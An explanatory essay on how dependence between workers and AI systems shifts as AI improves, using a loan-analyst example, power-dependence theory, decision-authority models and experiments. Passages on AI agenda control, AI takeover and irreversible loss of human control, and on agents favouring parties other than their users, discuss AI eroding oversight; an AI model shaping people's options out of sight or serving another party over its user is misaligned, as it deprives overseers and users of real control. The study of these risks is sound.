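# How people and AI systems depend on each other at work, and how the balance shifts as AI improves

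## What two-way dependence is and how to measure it

People and AI systems depend on each other at work when each side does worse without the other. For example, a bank's loan analyst might read applications with the help of a language model, which is software that is trained on large amounts of text and can summarise documents and draft recommendations. The model may help her get through more files and miss less. It needs someone to set the bank's appetite for risk, add facts that appear in no file, catch its errors and carry legal responsibility for the loan. The two sides rarely depend on each other equally, and each side's dependence changes at a different speed as AI improves. The imbalance bears on what people can still do unaided, who really decides and who gets the better terms. Sociologists developed a theory of such relationships long before it could be applied to AI.

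### Dependence as the source of power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship and objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries, and it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what B would have to give up to do so. A home builder who badly wants the house depends heavily on a lender if no one else will lend to him, but hardly at all if three other lenders would offer the same terms.

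A usually also wants something that B controls, so each has power over the other. Emerson called the difference between their powers A's power advantage, and the average of their dependences the relationship's cohesion. Even with equal power, two parties who need each other badly can each exert a great deal of control over the other.

One of Emerson's illustrations fits the arrival of AI rather well. Two children have only each other to play with, and they take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends the first but not the second. Emerson predicted that the first child would slowly come to dominate the second, because the first now has someone else to play with, even though the second is as good a playmate as before.

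Emerson describes four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources of it, give the stronger party a greater stake in the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. His example of the last is organised labour. He distinguishes these from "cost reduction", where the weaker party changes its own values so that giving way hurts less. An analyst does this when she comes to see deferring to the software as good practice, and she remains as dependent on it as before.

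Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to firms in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, the main statement of resource dependence theory. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) illustrate it with General Motors and Fisher Body. The carmaker could not readily buy car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher had no other customer of that size. The theory holds that managers try to reduce such dependence by the least constraining means that will work. They keep a second supplier if they can; if not, they form alliances, offer the other firm a board seat, or buy it. The evidence for these particular tactics is uneven, but the theory's account of where dependence comes from does not rest on it. Davis and Cobb note that the original studies of mergers and shared directors used data on whole industries, which may be weak evidence about single firms,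 and that by the 1990s major buyers and suppliers rarely shared directors at all.

### The AI intermediary and the party behind it

An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that stands between a decision-maker and the information they use, or between their decision and its execution. *RADAR*, a World Bank study of how AI systems handle public services (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), likewise distinguishes informational from operational intermediaries. As evidence on the informational kind, it cites Pew Research Center figures for web search in the United States. When the results include an AI-written summary, users click through to a source 8% of the time, against 15% otherwise. They click the summary's own citations in only 1% of visits, so most of them rely on the summary without opening the pages it describes.

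Anthropic's *Project Deal* illustrates the action side. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, let its San Francisco staff trade personal belongings through AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell or buy, and the agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled with one another. They struck 186 deals, and the employees brought in the goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, and handed them over. Such an agent has only the authority its user gives it. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), the user already has the right to act in the account, and the legal dispute is over whether a machine may act there for them.

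Emerson's theory requires two parties who want things, so a tool without goals of its own cannot be one of them. Agency law makes a similar distinction, since a human agent agrees to act under someone else's control, whereas software makes no such agreement (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). The other party is therefore usually a firm, and *AI side* here means the AI system together with whoever controls it, normally its supplier or the employer that deploys it. Dorri and Zwick's *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (2025), which applies Emerson's theory to AI systems that store years of a customer's history, likewise treats the AI and the organisation behind it as one partner. An AI with goals of its own would itself be a party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers that case for AI far more capable than people, and attributes human leverage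 to what the AI needs from people and the losses they could impose on it if bargaining failed.

Which firm counts as the AI side depends on the relationship. When the analyst negotiates her pay, the bank is on the AI side, because it decides how much of her work the software does. When the bank renews its software contract, the supplier is on the AI side and the bank is one of the dependents.

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, and *real authority* is actual influence over what is decided. If the analyst signs every approval but has not departed from the model's recommendation in a year, she still has formal authority but may have lost some of her real authority.

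### Use, trust and delegation are different things

From here on, *dependence* means how much one party would lose if the other party's contribution were withdrawn. People often measure something else and call it dependence.

Frequency of use is the most common substitute for a direct measure of dependence, but the two can differ. Someone may run a spell-checker all day and lose almost nothing without it, while a tax adviser may consult a database only twice a year and be stuck if it disappears. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) defines dependence by how essential and irreplaceable employees feel AI to be. Across two experiments and two surveys, employees who depended more on AI felt more powerful in dealings with their boss and were more willing to speak up. This is an example of Emerson's second variable, the availability of alternatives, because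 employees can get advice from AI instead of their manager. Depending more on one party can therefore mean depending less on another. However, the study measures employees' perceptions, and they may overestimate or underestimate how hard AI would be to replace.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, contrasts trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, the observable behaviour of taking the advice. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, for instance because the employer has removed the old procedure. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests, also recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependency apart. One instrument it covers, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, includes cognitive preoccupation as one of its three components. Knowing how preoccupied an employee is may be useful,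 but her manager could not use it to work out how many loans she could process during an outage.

*Delegation* is the share of a task or decision handed to the AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with a negotiation game, shows how far this share can vary within one task. Players with an AI advisor or coach reviewed its suggestions and drafted their own offers, while players who used the delegate let it choose and execute a move that they couldn't veto or change. How much people delegate can differ from how much they depend on the AI. A player who hands over every move may be an excellent negotiator who is saving effort and depends on the AI for little. Someone who writes every word himself still depends on the AI heavily if it gave him an outline he could not have produced.

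### A simple measure

Emerson gave no formula for dependence and held that no single operational definition was the right one. The measure below is an illustration made for this account, and so are its numbers. It compares what the human and the AI produce together with what each would produce alone:

- human dependence = (joint output − human alone) / joint output
- AI-side dependence = (joint output − AI alone) / joint output
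- *asymmetry of dependence* = human dependence − AI-side dependence

Let output be the number of loan applications handled correctly in a week.

| Stage | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Human dependence | AI-side dependence | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 50 | 80 | 25% | 37.5% | −12.5 points |
| Later: better AI | 60 | 78 | 84 | 29% | 7% | +21 points |
| Later still: weaker human | 48 | 78 | 84 | 43% | 7% | +36 points |

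(The last column uses unrounded figures.) In the early stage, withdrawing the AI means losing 20 of 80 applications and withdrawing the analyst means losing 30, so the AI side depends more on the analyst than the analyst does on the AI. By the last stage, withdrawing the AI would mean losing 36 applications and withdrawing the analyst would mean losing 6.

Subtracting the AI's dependence from the human's gives asymmetry = (AI alone − human alone) / joint output. The balance can therefore shift because the AI improves or because the human gets worse. Between the first two rows, the AI improves from 50 to 78 while the analyst's own ability stays the same. Her dependence rises only slightly, from 25% to 29%, but the AI's dependence on her falls sharply. Between the second and third rows, the AI stays the same and her *unaided skill*, how well she performs with no AI available, falls from 60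 to 48. Loss of unaided skill through lack of practice is called *deskilling*. Training could reverse this second change but would do much less about the first, which was not caused by lack of practice. A manager who watches only weekly results would miss the deskilling, since the desk completes 84 applications in both rows.

The measure leaves out a good deal.

The "AI alone" figure combines two properties. *Capability* is how good the AI's output is when it works, and *reliability* is how often it works as intended. A system that would get 80 applications right in a week of uninterrupted running, but runs only 97.5% of the time, scores 78. The figure also does not account for legal requirements. If a loan were invalid without a human signature, AI-alone output would be zero and AI-side dependence would be 100%.

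Joint output also varies, depending on whether the analyst can tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, which Raees and Papangelis treat as the core of appropriate reliance. If she cannot, the pair may do worse than one of its members would alone, which makes the measure negative. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites its earlier finding that experienced open-source programmers completed tasks 20% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. If that means 20% more time per task, their dependence on those tools was −20%, and they would have worked faster without them.

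Emerson's second variable is the availability of alternatives. Each "alone" figure stands in for an *outside option*, what a party would get if the arrangement ended (bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point), but real outside options are often better than working alone. Suppose the desk could handle 82 applications with a rival's software. Losing the present supplier would then reduce its output from 84 applications to 82, or by about 2%, while losing AI altogether would still reduce it by 43%. These figures leave out the *switching cost*, what it costs a user to move from one AI supplier to another. Dorri and Zwick argue that this cost grows when the system's record of past dealings cannot move with the user, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure it. The same reasoning applies to the bank's dependence on the analyst. The early desk's dependence on having an analyst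 is 37.5%, but if the bank can hire an equally good one next week, it depends very little on the one it has. Analysts acting together would be much harder to replace.

Finally, the percentages are based on applications, but the parties care about other things. If this desk shuts, a supplier with a thousand client banks loses one subscription, no matter how much the desk produced. The measure best suits the relationship between analyst and employer, because the employer owns the output.

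### Sudden withdrawal and never having adopted AI

All the figures so far measure what would happen if the AI vanished tomorrow. They don't show whether the bank should have adopted it in the first place. Losing the AI now could hurt the bank even if it would have been better off never adopting it.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losing a tool from losing skill. When performance drops after someone removes a tool, the drop may show only that a useful tool is missing. To learn whether the person has changed, one must compare her with how she would have been after a different history. In the second row of the table, the analyst falls from 84 to 60 if the system goes down, though she has lost no skill. In the third row, she falls from 84 to 48. If we assume she would still be at 60 had the bank never bought the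 software, then 24 of the 36 applications lost in an outage reflect the missing tool and 12 reflect deskilling.

In the third row, the bank is still better off than if it had never adopted AI, with 84 applications instead of 60, but it is also more exposed than ever before. The withdrawal figure matters for outages and bargaining because it describes what one party faces if the other withdraws now. It is also used to test *fallback*, a person's ability to take over when the AI fails or is unavailable.

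Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a person's skills might also have changed without AI. An analyst who had kept working unaided might have improved with practice from 60 applications to 66. In that case, deskilling, including the progress she never made, accounts for 18 of the 36 lost applications, and the benefit of having adopted AI also shrinks to 18. The loss on sudden withdrawal would still be 43%. A before-and-after test of the same person would miss the six applications she would have gained through practice.

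Researchers compare groups of people because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Even the simpler "human alone" figure is getting harder to obtain. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with a larger pool of programmers, but concluded that it could not reliably show how much AI now speeds up their work, mainly because a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes the measured benefit too low. If the people who refuse would also lose the most without AI, an estimate of dependence based on the volunteers will also be too low.

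## How AI intermediaries gain influence over decisions that people formally make

When a self-employed caterer applies to borrow $30,000, the bank's software works on the file before the loan analyst opens it and again after she signs.

The software first selects the twelve documents that look most relevant from the caterer's record of sixty. The analyst can't see what the other forty-eight contain and may not know they exist. The software then summarises the bank statements as "irregular income", which is fair but omits that the business shuts every January and recovers every February. Next, it ranks the week's 84 applications and puts the caterer 70th. The analyst sees the order but not how close the scores were, and she doesn't reach the caterer's application until Friday afternoon.

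The software gives a single recommendation, to decline the loan, which hides alternatives such as lending $20,000 or setting lower repayments in winter. The analyst checks the summary's figures against the documents it cites. This will catch a misread number but not a missing document, because the software chose which documents to cite. After she signs, the software writes to the caterer, updates the bank's records and closes the file. She sees that the task is complete, but she doesn't know what reason the letter gave unless she opens it.

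Facts lost at an early step are also missing from the later ones. Suppose selection keeps 95 of every 100 relevant facts and the summary keeps 90% of those. About 86 reach the analyst, and she can't recover the other 14 by reading the summary more carefully. She could open the full record, but doing that for all 84 files would use up the time the software was supposed to save.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, calls this kind of influence agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes AI that shapes which options people see without casting a vote itself. He considers it the subtlest way for people to lose control, because they never learn what the AI left out.

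### Why an uninformed superior accepts advice

A junior colleague who prepared the files would have much the same influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how a subordinate can control a decision that belongs to a superior. In their model, both can put effort into investigating the options, and each may or may not learn which are good. Some options are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than choose at random. A superior who has learned enough picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned enough, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. She has formal authority in both cases, but in the second he has real authority.

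Some invented figures show why she accepts. Suppose that approving an application unread loses the bank $200 on average, and declining it earns nothing. Loans that the software recommends earn $300 on average, while loans that the analyst picks after a full investigation earn $500. She should follow her own judgement if she has investigated, but otherwise the software's $300 beats either approving unread or declining. Following the software makes sense even if she knows that the bank tuned it to favour lending volume more than she would. She should stop only if the tuning differs so much from her own priorities that the recommended loans do worse than declining.

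In the model, the software determines a share (1 − E) × e of the decisions, where E is the chance that the analyst has informed herself and e is the chance that the software has a usable recommendation. If she investigates 60 of every 100 files and the software has a usable recommendation for 90% of files, it determines 36 decisions. If her workload grows and she investigates only 20, it determines 72. Improving the software from 90% to 99% would have raised the original 36 only to about 40. A busy month can therefore shift more real authority to the software than a new version does, even though she still signs all 100 decisions.

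Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common where firms adopt AI to get through more work. The economist Joshua Gans applied related reasoning to machines in slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He considered a case in which people's judgement gets worse as they monitor a wider range of situations, and human oversight eventually gives way to machine authority.

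In the original model, a superior may hand over authority to encourage initiative, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Software, unlike a human subordinate, does not lose motivation in this way. Its effort depends on what the supplier or employer spends on data and reliability, and its "preferences" come from the objectives they set. The employer now has to worry about the person's effort instead.

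### Leaving authority with people to keep them attentive

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give the final decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices may match the employer's aims more closely, but the AI sometimes fails, and then the employer needs a person who has already learned about the decision. People work harder to inform themselves when they can act on what they learn. The employer may therefore leave the decision with the person even when the AI would decide better, and may spend less on making the AI reliable.

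This simplified version uses invented numbers. Suppose the bank has 100 applications, and each is worth 1 to the bank if the AI finds an answer and the bank follows it. An answer from the analyst is worth 0.9, because she slightly favours familiar kinds of borrower, and having no answer is worth 0. The analyst gets 1 if the bank adopts her answer, 0.5 if it adopts the AI's, and 0 if there is no answer. Her chance of working out an answer is 0.8 times what she gains by having one.

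If a person has authority over the decision and the AI works half the time, she gets 0.25 on average when she has no answer of her own. Having an answer adds 0.75, so she finds one 60% of the time. If the AI has authority, her answer matters only in the half of cases where the AI fails. Having an answer then adds only 0.5 on average, so she finds one 40% of the time.

| AI reliability | Analyst decides: she finds an answer | Value to employer | AI decides: she finds an answer | Value to employer |
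|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 74.0 | 40% | 68.0 |
| 70% | 52% | 80.4 | 24% | 76.5 |
| 95% | 42% | 92.9 | 4% | 95.2 |

At 50% and 70% reliability, the employer does better by letting the analyst decide. At 95%, it does better by letting the AI decide, even though the analyst has almost stopped looking at the files by then.

The table also shows why the employer might underinvest in reliability. With the analyst in charge, raising reliability from 50% to 70% would add 8 points if she kept working as before, but it adds only 6.4 because she eases off. If the improvement costs the equivalent of 7 points, the employer will not buy it. Miller (2020), in an account of the model for Stanford's business school, reports the stronger result that in some cases a better AI leaves the firm worse off, because people put in so much less effort.

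In one case of the model, which Athey and her co-authors call antagonistic AI, the analyst gets nothing from the AI's choices, so she has more to gain by finding her own answer. At 50% reliability she finds one 80% of the time, and the value to the employer rises from 74 to 82. Miller's example is a hiring manager who prefers candidates like himself. An unbiased AI that keeps proposing other people may lead him to read every application so he can argue for his favourites. He works harder, but partly to defend the bias the firm wanted to remove. If the firm lets the AI overrule him, he loses much of his reason to read the applications.

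### What people did with AI advice

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to study how much attention people withdraw in practice. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged whether 30 statements generated from Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, they saw a probability that it was true from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a further $20.

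Participants got 73.5% right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI every time (73.3%). When the AI put the probability at 50%, and so was no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. But they under-responded to the AI in the cases where it was most useful. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

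Participants also put in less effort in those cases, spending about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. Although they investigated less, they still gave their own view too much weight, unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who defers.

The reason seems to be overconfidence. Of the statements participants reported as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it only 0.1. Earlier work found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own information. A trained loan analyst may be more like the radiologists.

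In September 2024 a separate group tried five ways of dividing the work. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had described this second round in advance, with a plan for 2,000 participants to each judge eight claims under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
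| People decide and see one of only three possible AI signals | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

AI advice clearly helped when people made every decision. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident improved results by a further 2.6 points. After that, showing people the AI's advice on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

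The experiment gives the Athey model only modest support. Participants who saw the AI's probability put in 9% to 11% less effort than those who did not, depending on the measure, but the quality of their own information barely fell. The clearest drop was on statements the AI rated as very likely false, where the chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues cite a larger effect in a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40% and people did better overall with the less precise version.

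In an August 2026 version of their paper, they also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access. The most accurate arrangement would have people decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. If people had to decide every case with the AI's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. These predictions rest on the assumption that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If the predictions are right, requiring a person to make every decision would now reduce accuracy on this task.

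### When the AI acts for someone

A person sees an adviser's recommendation before anything happens, but an AI agent makes many choices between the instruction and the result, and the person may see only the result. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as a change from copilots to autopilots. One of its examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. The person giving the instruction hands over those decisions too, perhaps without having thought of them.

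Lawyers and economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about what is being done. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. For example, a commission can motivate a human broker to get a good price for a house, but it wouldn't motivate a software agent.

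There are good reasons to use agents anyway. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will reduce the effort and expense of searching, comparing and negotiating so much that people will attempt things they would not otherwise have bothered with. An agent can ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once and keep monitoring the job after booking it. Someone who buys a house once a decade could have help that draws on millions of transactions. That buyer may have more influence over the outcome than she would have had alone, even though she makes fewer of the choices.

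Shahidi and colleagues identify two reasons why an AI agent may act on the wrong preferences. The person it acts for may be unable to say fully what she wants, or the agent may misinterpret what she says. They expect better models to reduce the second problem, but the first may persist. That first problem matters more for some tasks than others. A house seller mostly cares about price and speed, which are easy to explain, but a buyer cares about light, noise, distance to a park and many other things, some of which she may discover only during viewings. An agent could help by pointing out patterns in the houses she likes, but if it also views and rejects houses for her, she may never discover some of what she wants.

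Small misunderstandings can matter a great deal when an AI has to account for many of a person's preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of potential partners on people's behalf, but represent those people slightly inaccurately. In the model, when enough characteristics are relevant, a person does better by meeting just two others face to face than by relying on the clones' search.

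In a negotiation, what the agent reveals can also affect the outcome. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. Her agent needs to know the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learns it can demand more. Suppose the buyer's agent pays $900 to a seller who would have accepted $600. The buyer gets only $100 of the $400 between her limit and the seller's minimum. She can see that the price is within her limit, but she can't see the seller's minimum, and unless she reads the exchange she won't know whether her agent revealed her limit.

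Erdogan and colleagues tested how such information affects agents by having copies of the same model trade with one another. In one auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked. When they knew everyone's exact values, they achieved 64.1%, because buyers offered too little, sellers asked too much, and worthwhile trades failed. In a separate exchange of goods, however, more information helped agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, which improved from 72.1% to 85.6%. A user who switches models may therefore change how her agent bargains without changing her instructions.

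The agent may also favour someone other than its user. Hadfield and Koh point out that a large market can absorb agents' mistakes if they are independent and average out to zero. A bias towards one marketplace that many agents share does not average out, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. They also report models in which the gap between an agent's choices and its user's preferences lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. Still, a user has little chance of detecting a bias that affects everyone, because she sees only her own purchases.

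### Feeling capable and having influence

People who lose influence through an intermediary may not feel any loss. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, they collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work. They define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself.

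Participants most often felt that AI had increased their agency by helping them complete tasks faster, think more clearly, handle emotions better and get on better with other people. One woman in Singapore believed that help with emails and meetings had earned her more respect and higher pay. Participants less often felt better able to navigate and shape complex systems and institutions, but one father who had known nothing about autism services felt able to judge the clinicians treating his son. Even those who felt more personal agency rarely felt they had power over how society was changing, and a German actor and writer said of AI's effects, "I can't stop it."

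Mistakes did little to discourage people from using AI. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had improved her life overall.

The study relies on people's own accounts, so it can't show how much real influence they gained or lost. It also recruited only daily users, which leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot and stopped using it. Several of its authors work at Google, which sells a chatbot. Still, the study suggests that an organisation should not use how empowered staff say they feel as a measure of who makes the decisions.

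Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring control from the structure of decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can together settle a choice, and *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Their three measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who is in them.

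Imagine a credit committee of five people that decides by majority. There are ten minimal coalitions, each with three people, and every member belongs to six of them. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and each would affect this committee differently:

- The bank automates two members out of their seats. The minimal coalitions shrink to two people, and fewer people take part in deciding.
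- The bank gives one of the five seats to an AI. The minimal coalitions still have three members, but six of the ten now include the AI.
- All five people keep their seats, but an AI chooses which 20 of 200 applications they see. Every coalition looks exactly as it did before.

The third is agenda control, which would not show up in a count of who votes. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that AI evaluations also measure whether a system shapes which alternatives reach people.

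Their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They use it as a marker for how close a group is to losing control irreversibly. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AI systems in control would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. But five people who must all agree also form a single minimal coalition, even with no AI involved. Such a coalition indicates a loss of *human* control only if its membership shows one, so the third measure matters at least as much as the second. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would assess these effects when new AI models come out.

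### Does the person in the loop still decide?

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person "in the loop" to review or approve what the AI proposes. There is a reasonable case that this person still decides. The fact-checkers overruled the AI too often, which made them less accurate. Power in Emerson's sense also exists when nobody uses it, so an analyst who could reject any recommendation, or get the bank to retune the software, has some power over the software even if she rejects nothing all year.

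She can also control the general pattern of decisions without examining each one. Suppose the software gets 8 of each week's 84 applications wrong, and she picks five at random and reads their full records. She has about a 40% chance of finding an error in a given week, and over 99% within ten weeks. She no longer decides most cases herself, but she can still find out that the software is performing badly and have it changed, much as a manager with a large staff keeps control.

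That defence works only if she reads the full records. If she checks the software's summaries instead, she may find nothing in ten weeks, because the omissions happened earlier. The defence also doesn't help the caterer, whose application is already closed.

Boudreaux suggests watching signs such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how widely the AI's authority extends. The override rate means little by itself. A bank analyst who overrides 2% of recommendations may be catching every error made by software that is wrong 2% of the time, or missing every error made by software that is wrong 10% of the time and rejecting a few good recommendations instead. To tell which is happening, the bank needs to know how often she overrides the software when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

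Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

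These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The caterer's application would therefore come under Article 14 from December 2027. The bank would have to give the analyst a real way to reject the software's recommendation, and an approval button alone would not be enough. But the article sets no minimum time per file or share of records that she must read in full, so the bank could give her every power the article lists and still send her 84 summaries a week.

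## What AI still needs from people, and how roles change

The loan analyst helps set goals, adds missing facts, catches errors, takes over when the software goes down and carries legal responsibility. Better software reduces the need for some of these roles much faster than for others.

### Deciding what counts as a good outcome

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction uses available data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment here means finding out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A bank would refuse a payment it knew was fraudulent, but when it is unsure, it also has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a fraud through.

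If missing a fraud costs a bank $200 and annoying an honest customer costs $10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If annoying the customer costs $50, the threshold rises to 20%. When the software puts the chance of fraud at 10%, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case but allow it in the second.

Without judgment, even perfect prediction can be worthless. Suppose a bank is considering a new loan for two types of business, seasonal and newly opened. Nobody has worked out what the loan would earn, and for each type it seems equally likely to make $100 or lose $150. The average is a $25 loss, so the bank lends to no one, even if its software can tell the two types apart every time. Now suppose an analyst works out that the loan makes $100 on seasonal businesses and loses $150 on new ones. If half the applicants are seasonal,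 the bank can earn an average of $50 per application, but only if it can also tell the two types apart. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult.

Better prediction can also reduce the need for judgment. If fraud detection software almost always gives a probability of fraud close to 0% or 100%, the exact cost of annoying a customer by blocking a legitimate payment hardly matters.

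The 2019 model assumes that only people can exercise judgment, because an AI had no way to learn what people value beyond some simple experiments. That assumption is weaker now that a language model can suggest how much an annoyed customer costs the bank, or infer it from the bank's past decisions. But some of what counts as judgment in the 2019 model is a choice rather than an estimate. How much risk the bank should take depends on what its owners want, and even software that inferred their wishes perfectly would still get its goal from them.

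In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence: Prediction versus Judgment*, a 2018 working paper, the same three economists showed that people will let machines make some decisions that human input would improve.

### Why a better tool can make judgment more valuable

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) add a second kind of judgment. Payoff judgment is the ability to value outcomes, and the new kind, opportunity judgment, is the ability to notice something worth doing or improving. Both are separate from implementation skill, such as drawing up a design or writing text. In their model, a person improves a piece of work round by round until she can't see anything else to improve. A tool replaces some of her implementation skill, but she benefits from it only when she finds something to do with it.

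Suppose each improvement is worth 10 after costs. Someone with a 50% chance of spotting each next improvement makes one on average before failing to spot another, while someone with an 80% chance makes four. If a tool raises the value of each improvement to 15, the less observant person gains 5 and the more observant one gains 20.

Payoff judgment doesn't always become more valuable in this way. A tool may lead people to reduce their effort so much that they succeed less often, which leaves fewer successes where good payoff judgment can help. There is little evidence that separates these skills. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition, in which an AI tool helped weaker debaters become clearer and stronger ones improve in credibility and refutation. They interpret clarity as implementation and the other two as judgment, but the experiment did not measure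 judgment separately.

Full automation requires someone to set the judgment in advance, through rules or training data. Suppose the bank loses a tenth of the observant person's ability to spot improvements by doing this, reducing her 80% to 72%. The automated system then makes about 2.6 improvements instead of four, and each would have to be worth 56% more to make up the difference. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because a person can achieve more with them.

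That conclusion depends on how much judgment automation loses. If better AI cuts the loss from a tenth to a hundredth, the automated system makes 3.8 improvements, and lower running costs could easily make up for the remaining gap. The model also treats automated judgment as fixed before work starts, whereas current AI agents can change their approach partway through a task. The argument therefore fits a computer-aided design program better than it fits an agent that is getting better at choosing what to do.

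### Supplying knowledge that is not in the file

Even very capable AI software will misread a caterer's accounts if it hasn't been told that she closes every January. The economist Friedrich Hayek was describing this kind of knowledge in 1945 when he argued that no central planner could run an economy, because the relevant facts are scattered among the people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when AI makes such facts easy to record and send elsewhere.

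One of their examples is a chain of cafés. As long as only the local manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the chain does best if she owns the shop and its ovens. She then has a strong reason to learn what people like, because she could still earn money from that knowledge if she fell out with the franchiser. If the franchiser owns the ovens, she couldn't do that, so she makes less effort to learn. But if AI can extract the same knowledge from sales data, the franchiser can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and can coordinate the cafés as well.

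For a chain of identical cafés, the model guarantees that central ownership is better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

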